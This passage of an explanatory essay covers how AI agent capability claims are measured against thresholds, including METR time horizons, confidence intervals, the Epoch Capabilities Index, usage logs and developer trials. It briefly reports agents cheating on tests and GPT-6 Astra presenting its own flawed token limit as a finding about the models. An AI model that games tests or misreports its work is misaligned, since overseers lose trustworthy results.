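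The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. But none of the 15 pieces of work METR reviewed was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

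Those were rough estimates by METR's staff, and four passing runs is a very small sample. The agent also used a simple harness, and both projects had unusually strict standards. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were attempts at 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI later criticized. METR asked the maintainers whether they would accept each change, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it.

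The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores for the models were on average about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' scores. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for the variation in their judgments. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

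The adjustment may make the models look slightly worse or slightly better than they are. Maintainers could have recognized some of the human changes and approved them for that reason, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore whether a change came with proper tests, which could make the models look better, since missing that requirement was the most common failing in the earlier study.

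METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. It checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. This is surprising given how many overly strict tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark. One possible explanation is that the strict tests rejected some working changes that the maintainers also rejected, but for being badly written.

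The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. All five models are more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for current ones. METR found weak evidence that the gap had been growing, but the result depended on which models it included.

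How much code quality matters depends on the threshold. An attacker doesn't need clean code or good documentation, so an automatic check that an exploit works may be enough to establish a hacking capability. But if the claim is that an agent can do a day's software work, somebody has to be able to use and maintain the result. Suppose the agent in the worked example passes every hidden test without cheating in 56% of its runs, and experienced programmers would accept half of those passing programs. Its success rate is then 28%, well below the 50% cut-off. The evaluator should decide before the first run whether the claim requires only passing the automatic checks or also producing work that programmers would accept.

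## From run results to an estimate with error bars

Once reviewers have settled the scores, the evaluator knows how often the agent passed each task. But a threshold usually concerns one task length, and a suite may have only a few tasks close to it. The 228 tasks in METR's suite take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. To use all of them, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people need, and takes the time horizon from the curve.

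### The curve behind a time horizon

The method assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For a task that takes people a time t, the chance p is

> p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings that separate t from h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

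Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so p is about 23%. At the 80% horizon, the agent succeeds four times for every failure, so the slope times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes.

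An agent with the same 50% horizon and a steeper slope would be much more dependable on short tasks:

| Slope | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 48 minutes |
| 1.2 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 8% | 1 hour 48 minutes |

A threshold written in hours should include a success rate. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

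In a March research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains how it finds h and b. For any pair of values, the formula gives a probability for each result in the data, and a computer searches for the pair that makes the actual results most likely. The fit divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so sixteen variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

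The fitted curve has only two parameters, so changing one end also changes the other. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the limits of time horizons that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks it rarely passes, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

In an even stranger example from the March note, Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A steep curve assigns almost no probability to failures on trivial tasks, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve. An evaluator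 testing a ten-hour threshold could therefore reach a different verdict because the agent had failed some tasks that take people a few minutes.

### Why 300 runs can be worth only 60

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example runs each of the 50 day-long jobs six times, and the agent passes 56% of the 300 runs. If the runs were independent, like coin tosses, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 300), or 5.6 percentage points. The interval would run from 50.4% to 61.6%, so the evaluator could conclude that the agent had passed the 50% cut-off.

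But runs of the same task tend to turn out the same way. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed another third, so repeated runs were informative mainly for the rest. If the success rates in that remaining third were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about 0.78.

Taking 0.8 as a round figure, we can work out how many independent runs would carry the same information. For m runs per task and a correlation of r, the number of runs has to be divided by

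> 1 + (m − 1) × r

With six runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 60 independent runs. The margin of error grows to 12.6 points and the interval widens to 43–69%, so the results don't settle whether the system has crossed the threshold.

Rerunning the same tasks hardly helps. Even with unlimited runs, 50 tasks with this correlation are equivalent to at most 50 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5, independent runs. Spreading the 300 runs over 100 tasks, three runs each, would be equivalent to about 115. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take roughly 220 tasks with six runs each, or 240 with two runs each. New tasks cost far more to build than old ones cost to rerun, so evaluators are tempted to add runs instead and report a margin of error that is much too small.

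The appropriate margin of error also depends on what the evaluator is claiming. If the claim covers only these 50 jobs, the choice of jobs adds no uncertainty, and the margin from run-to-run variation is only about 2.5 points. The agent would then be clearly above 50%. The wider margin applies if the claim is about day-long software jobs in general, assuming the 50 are a fair sample of them. Most readers will interpret a capability claim in this general sense.

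In METR's data, an AI's runs of the same task are strongly correlated. Fithian found that the runs either all passed or all failed for 83% of the pairs of AI and task. A standard model that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%, which is already high because many of the tasks are very easy or very hard for the AI.

When runs are correlated, an agent is more dependable than its average suggests, because an agent that passes a task once has a good chance of passing it again. This matters to anyone who plans to give it the same kind of job every week. If runs were independent, the agent in the earlier example, with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, would have an even chance of four successes in a row only on tasks of about 35 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes in a row was only 2.3 to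 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which would be about an hour and 40 minutes for this agent.

### Resampling the tasks and runs

A time horizon has no simple formula for its margin of error, so METR uses a method called a hierarchical bootstrap. It treats the existing results as a stand-in for all the results that METR might have collected, and draws new datasets from them:

1. Draw families of tasks at random until there are as many as in the original suite. The same family can come up more than once, so the new set will contain some families twice and omit others.
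2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, draw runs in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the new dataset and record the time horizon.

If an evaluator repeats this 1,000 times and discards the 25 lowest and 25 highest horizons, the range of the rest is a 95% confidence interval. The evaluator draws families first because tasks in the same family can be almost as alike as runs of the same task. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families.

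The intervals for strong models stretch so far upward because some of the new datasets are missing most of the few long tasks that the model fails. With so few failures on long tasks, the curve falls slowly and may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs had a similar effect.

A bootstrap reflects only the variation in the data it starts from. If experts overestimated the human time for every long task, each resampled dataset would contain the same overestimates. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, that reviewers missed some cheating, or that the suite represents the wrong kind of work.

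### Comparing the interval with a threshold

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An evaluator can compare that interval with three possible cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Position of the interval | Verdict from the interval alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Entirely above the cut-off | Ruled in, by half an hour |
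| 16 hours | On both sides of it | Open |
| 40 hours | On both sides of it | Open |

The model had probably crossed the 8-hour threshold, but this result is less secure than it appears in the table, because a fairly small error in the human times could bring the lower limit below 8 hours.

The 16-hour result also calls for caution because METR published it with a warning about measurements above that length. Mythos Preview might have had a horizon of 17 hours or 50, and the suite could not reliably distinguish between the two.

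An estimate of "at least 16 hours" does not show that the model probably falls short of a 40-hour threshold, because it is a lower bound and no task in the suite was anywhere near 40 hours long. The upper limit of 55 hours depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so I would not treat even a 60-hour threshold as ruled out.

For the reasons given earlier, an open result is enough to justify safeguards against a serious danger, but not to let the model work unsupervised.

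### How much the analysis moves the result

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The program had used regularization, a penalty used to keep a model from following chance patterns too closely. Its penalty on steep slopes was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, whose curves fall to 50% near the end of the suite, and lowered those of weak models. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

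Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That could change whether a model close to a threshold is judged to have crossed it, but it is small compared with the confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The mistake would also have made progress look faster than it was, since it inflated newer models' horizons more, but the effect on the long-term trend must be small because a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling.

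METR then tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the limits of the suite:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
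| Standard method, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these fall within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the last is right at the bottom. If the threshold were eight hours, an evaluator would put the model above the threshold with either of the first two methods and below it with the other three.

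METR tested each method by hiding one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions, which suggests that fitting a separate slope for each model was partly fitting noise.

METR doubts that contamination explains the drop on private tasks. The drop came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized information about RE-Bench. The model also did well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. Even without contamination, a handful of tasks can apparently change a horizon estimate by 40%.

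### When the human times are uncertain

METR used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high, so these errors don't simply cancel out, and strong models can appear to pass longer tasks than they did.

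To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the human times and measured how the horizons changed. It then projected the trend backward to guess what the horizons would have been with no error, which produced the adjusted figures for Opus 4.6. The projection is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

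In the November 29 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If both sides of the Mythos Preview interval widened by that much on a logarithmic scale, its lower limit would fall from 8.5 hours to about 7.8, and the evaluator could no longer conclude that the model had crossed the 8-hour threshold.

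A systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all faster, or all slower, than average by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, as described earlier, raises the horizons, but METR's adjustment for random error lowers them, so even the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

The doubling time is much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. It could still change if stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks. But the evidence that time horizons are growing exponentially is currently much stronger than the evidence that any particular model has passed eight hours.

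### Whether the curve has the right shape

Fithian's October reanalysis, which found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, instead of the standard straight line. It also uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so two tasks that take people the same time can have different difficulties.

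On all 12 of Fithian's measures, the flexible models predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard approach did. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, within that flat stretch. Some estimates for these AIs moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis makes little difference to current thresholds of several hours.

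Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons. The item-response model's ability scores are almost identical to METR's horizons when put on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of improving ability even where its conversion into minutes is poor. That would reassure someone tracking progress more than someone whose policy refers to a specific number of minutes. Longer tasks could also introduce new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line assumption would hide.

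Allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty has a large effect on the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length, including unusually hard ones that an agent may fail every time. Zhao reports that switching between these two measures changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Moss also found that four growth trends fit the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future, so a close fit to past results is weak support for a forecast of when models will cross a threshold.

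Extending the curve to longer tasks is also risky because its shape doesn't establish how the risk of failure changes within a task. Some analysts have inferred from it that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but Zhao shows that the same curve could arise if the risk stayed constant or even increased within each task, provided that some tasks were much harder than others. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for much of the effect. The tasks were artificial, but the results show why an evaluator can't assume that the opening hours of a 40-hour job are as easy as a short job.

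### Combining many benchmarks

A time horizon depends on one suite, and it becomes less useful when models can do nearly everything in it. Composite indices avoid this by combining results from many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale of general capability even if they were tested on different benchmarks years apart.

The index also uses item-response theory. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is roughly

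> 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same kind of curve as the one for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of how long tasks take humans. If models that do well elsewhere get low scores on a benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty. Old and new benchmarks can share a scale as long as enough models have taken both.

An ECI value has no natural unit, so Epoch AI also publishes the score that a model with a given value should get on each benchmark. It lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. These intervals don't overlap, so o3 was very probably the more capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, has an interval that overlaps both. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 4.7-point width of Gemini's interval corresponds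 to about four months of progress.

Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. If the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that both models took is wrong, both models' values may be off in the same direction while the difference between them is accurate. In November, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a version of the ECI that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of values, each covering all the AI models. If one AI model scores higher than another in 97% of those sets, there is a 97% probability, given the Bayesian model's assumptions, that it is more capable.

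Statistical models can also separate an AI system's ability from the errors of individual benchmarks. If a system scores far higher on one benchmark than its other results would predict, the statistical model can attribute part of the excess to that benchmark, where the answers may have leaked. This doesn't work if the same problem affects most of the benchmarks. The general ability that the statistical model estimates may also partly reflect size, since larger systems tend to do better on almost everything. Scaling laws, which predict scores from a system's size and training, usually ignore errors in the scores. A combined model can use size to help predict ability, then use ability to predict scores while allowing for error.

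An agent's score also depends on its harness. *Agent Psychometrics* splits an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the harness, then uses them to predict results for untested combinations. This could save evaluators a lot of money. But if the method simply adds the two parts, it will miss cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another, as OpenCode did.

A composite index is most useful for thresholds about the overall pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one such threshold in connection with Anthropic's roughly doubled rate of improvement on the ECI. The index is a poor guide to any specific ability, because strength in mathematics can offset weakness in hacking or biology. A high value also doesn't guarantee that a model can do ordinary work. Hong found that six models fell short of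 Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

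## Checking the result against real use

A benchmark measures how an agent performs on tasks an evaluator chose, with instructions an evaluator wrote. To find out whether the result holds in real use, evaluators can study records of what people already do with an agent or run experiments with people at work. They can also give the agent an organization's real jobs and judge the output as they would an employee's.

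### What usage logs record

The company that runs a coding agent can see how long the agent works before the next human message, whether the user interrupts it and whether the user accepts the result. If the company also hosts the code, it can see whether someone later undoes the change.

These measures are easy to misread. A time horizon is measured by how long a task takes a person, so three hours of unattended work by an agent is not a three-hour time horizon. The agent might have finished a job that takes a person two days, or spent most of the three hours repeating the same failed repair. A user may interrupt because the agent is going wrong or because they have just remembered a detail. Fewer interruptions could reflect better work or less attentive users. Reverted changes are closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but teams also revert good code when their plans change, and bad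 code stays in place if nobody examines it.

Users also choose which jobs to delegate, and the logs omit the jobs they keep. Suppose users give an agent 1,000 jobs, accept the results of 850 and later revert 85 of those. The agent's work survives in 765 cases, or 76.5%. But suppose the users kept another 1,000 jobs because they expected the agent to fail. If it would have succeeded at 20% of those, its success rate over all 2,000 jobs would be about 48%. This selection can even hide progress. Users may trust a better agent with harder jobs, so the success rate in the logs may fall as the agent improves.

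Usage logs may not show when an agent has failed. A user who gives up on the agent can close the session without saying so and write the code by hand, and the log will look much like one from a satisfied user. Logs also don't record how long the work would have taken without the agent.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that in late 2025 Anthropic combined an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts with a survey of 132 of its own engineers and 53 interviews. Employees self-reported a 50% gain in productivity, which the transcripts alone could not have confirmed.

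### Estimating the time saved

In February, METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, it divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the estimated time it took with AI.

METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period once, even if several agents were running. To estimate the time without AI, METR used one language model to summarize the transcript and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful output. METR told the second model to ignore failed work, abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents. If someone typed messages in twelve periods, or two hours, and the second model estimated eight hours for the output,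 the time savings factor would be 4.

The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on an average active day, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others.

METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. The estimated time for that work isn't time saved. In a check of eight code changes by one staff member, the equivalent of 3.5 changes were work that person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time.

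The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings with no help from AI. The same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5.

The estimates of time without AI are probably too high as well. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones, and they were usually within a factor of two or three, mostly on the high side. The model tended to count a task as a success when the user quit without complaining. It also processed each transcript separately, so it could miss that a user had undone the work in the next session. When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own time savings, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. The figure for time with AI may be too low, since half an hour spent reading the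 agent's code without typing adds nothing to the total.

Transcripts are more useful for showing that a system has a capability than for showing that it lacks one, because a genuine success counts regardless of why the user chose the task. But even a very high success rate is little evidence of how the system would perform on tasks that nobody gave it.

Epoch AI used a similar method on public code, in the repository for OpenAI's Codex. It analyzed 7,524 changes that the project had accepted between April 2025 and mid-June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day on which a contributor was active:

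| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so Epoch AI could use the 24-hour mark without knowing how many hours the contributors actually worked. The rise since late 2025 is too large to be chance. The 2.0% for the first quarter represents only two days, so the next two quarters are a better baseline.

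The level of the estimates is harder to interpret. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also inferred working days from the dates when contributors saved their code, so a week's work saved only once would count as one extraordinarily productive day. Rejected changes don't appear in the results. Epoch AI calls its result an upper bound on the time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

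The amount of code can grow much faster than productivity. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

### Experiments with developers

Unlike logs, a randomized experiment can compare work done with and without AI. METR ran its first such trial on developer productivity from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced software engineers, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, so hard tasks were as likely to fall in one group as in the other.

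METR (2026) found that tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they believed that it had.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR published these results in February 2026:

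| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It also thinks the new data understate the speedup, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

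More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the other five, so it would save 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks, and AI saves 5 of their 60 hours, or about 8%. Randomizing the six tasks doesn't correct this, because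 the trial never measures the other four.

Some developers also did not finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they dropped the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence for how large the speedup had become.

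Surveys avoid these problems, but they depend on people's estimates of their own productivity, which in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what their team or managers would find valuable). They reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, although METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

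METR also distinguishes between speedups on the tasks people used to do, speedups on the tasks they do now, and gains in value. Suppose a programmer used to spend an eight-hour day on one repair. With AI, the repair takes four hours, and the programmer uses the other four to build a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only a quarter as much as the repair. The speedup on the old task is 2. The day's work would have taken 28 hours without AI, so the speedup on current tasks is 28 ÷ 8, or 3.5. The value of the day's work has risen by only 25%. A log analysis like METR's or Epoch AI's comes closest to measuring the speedup on current tasks.

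The latest experiment avoids task selection by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

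Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which should make it easier to recruit enthusiastic users. But the 1.8 is therefore the advantage of one model over another, and the pilot doesn't estimate how either compares with having no AI. This means the 1.8 and the 19% slowdown can't be read as points on one trend. The task also has a result that a computer can measure, so the advantage could be smaller in research that requires more judgment.

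### Giving agents an organization's own work

A speedup measures how well a person and an agent work together, but many capability thresholds concern what the agent can do alone. Epoch AI tests solo performance more directly by giving models tasks from its own staff's work.

The tests grew out of an attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, to automate his own job. Epoch AI counted a task as complete only if Ho would want to use the result in practice, and AI failed every task by that standard. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but it had so many errors of style and fact that he would rather have started again. Another system moved part of an article to Epoch AI's newsletter but then had trouble with the footnotes.

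In October, Epoch AI expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

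Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why a 65% score is still a failure. Someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee could make that mistake, meet most of the other requirements and still produce a misleading study. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into its chart, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from.

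The six models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the standard, even though two of them led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The October failures suggest why a model can rank high on the index and still fall short. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work where they had to infer what was wanted or judge what mattered. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark authors often choose tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

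Output that fails this demanding standard can still be useful. An employee might save hours by correcting a draft that meets 65% of the requirements, so these results are consistent with large speedups. The test can also understate progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them reliably, the average for the remaining tasks can stay low while automation spreads. Evaluators should report the removed tasks alongside the score.

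Even benchmarks based on paid work have this limitation. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI to become more useful as scores on these benchmarks rise, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could automate whole jobs.

### Whether rankings carry over to new tasks

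Companies often use a benchmark to choose between agents, so it helps to know whether the agents that lead on public tasks also lead on unfamiliar ones. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that evaluators should judge a ranking by how well it predicts the ranking on new tasks. They draw on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment.

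The competition had public leaderboards and a hidden evaluation. Patel and colleagues compared them using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.69 for planning the work, based on 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying it out, based on 13 teams.

The paper's argument focuses most on the execution result, but the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking could have been moderately useful or badly misleading, and Patel and colleagues call the result "suggestive only". It does count against the idea that the two rankings were almost the same, because the whole interval is below 0.85, the level above which they propose that their worry would no longer apply. For planning, the upper limit is right at 0.85, so that comparison is less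 clear. Many teams were also tied, with only eight different public scores among the 20, which limits how well any public ranking could predict the hidden one.

An evaluator checking a threshold should consider scores as well as rankings. In planning, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. A similar drop would take the agent in the worked example from 56% to about 45%, below the 50% cut-off, even if the ranking of agents did not change.

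A hidden evaluation is still a benchmark, and success on it does not guarantee success at work. Patel and colleagues therefore propose harder tests. They would rank agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check whether the ranking holds for others, such as hydraulic pumps. They would also reword requests without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "Chiller 6" with "Unit-CHX-06". They have set conditions under which they would publish their position as refuted. One is that the three agents with the best public scores drop out of the top five in fewer than 10% of comparisons with held-out tasks.

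Some of the instability may come from the scoring. Evaluators often use language models to judge work that a simple test can't check. Patel and colleagues cite an industrial benchmark on which such a judge was less reliable than people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.61 on a sample of 30 scenarios, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. In another system, a more restrictive prompt raised the agreement between a language model's classifications and those of a rule-based program from 0.68 to 0.91. An evaluator who changed the judge's prompt between the benchmark and the field could therefore create a gap in scores unrelated to the agent's performance.

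Evaluators can sometimes check the agent's actions against fixed rules instead. For the benchmark Gaia2, a program compares each run with a sequence of correct steps written by people. On 450 runs that people had also labeled, 99% of the runs the program accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. This check requires specifying the correct steps in advance, which is rarely possible for open-ended work.

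### When a gap counts against the benchmark

Suppose the agent in the worked example passes 56% of its day-long software jobs, and an evaluator then collects 200 day-long jobs from companies, choosing them at random so that nobody can hold back the difficult ones. The agent attempts them with the same harness and limits, and the companies accept only 25% of its work. This gap is too large to be due to chance and has several possible explanations.

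The evaluator can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. Programmers could write hidden tests for the companies' jobs, to the same standard as those in the benchmark. If the agent then passes about 55% of the jobs, the benchmark correctly predicted how often it would pass such tests, and the companies were asking for something more, such as readable code. If it passes only 25%, the scoring doesn't explain the gap. The evaluator could then rewrite the companies' instructions to be as complete as the benchmark's and run the jobs again. A rise to 55% would mean that the agent can do the work but has trouble with vague requests. If the rate stays at 25%, the benchmark's jobs were easier than ordinary ones of the same length, and the claim that the agent can do day-long software jobs in general is false.

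By this standard, METR's 2025 trial, which timed experienced people using AI on projects they already knew, refuted the inference that a tool with good benchmark scores must save such people time. It did not refute the benchmarks of its time, which tested agents working alone on tasks with fixed scoring. Epoch AI's results are likewise strong evidence against concluding from a high value on its index that a model can replace an employee, but they don't undermine the index as a measure of benchmark performance. The competition comes closer to a direct test because its public and hidden tasks were meant to measure the same ability. However, the execution comparison included only 13 teams, too few to establish how well the public leaderboard predicts performance on the hidden tasks.

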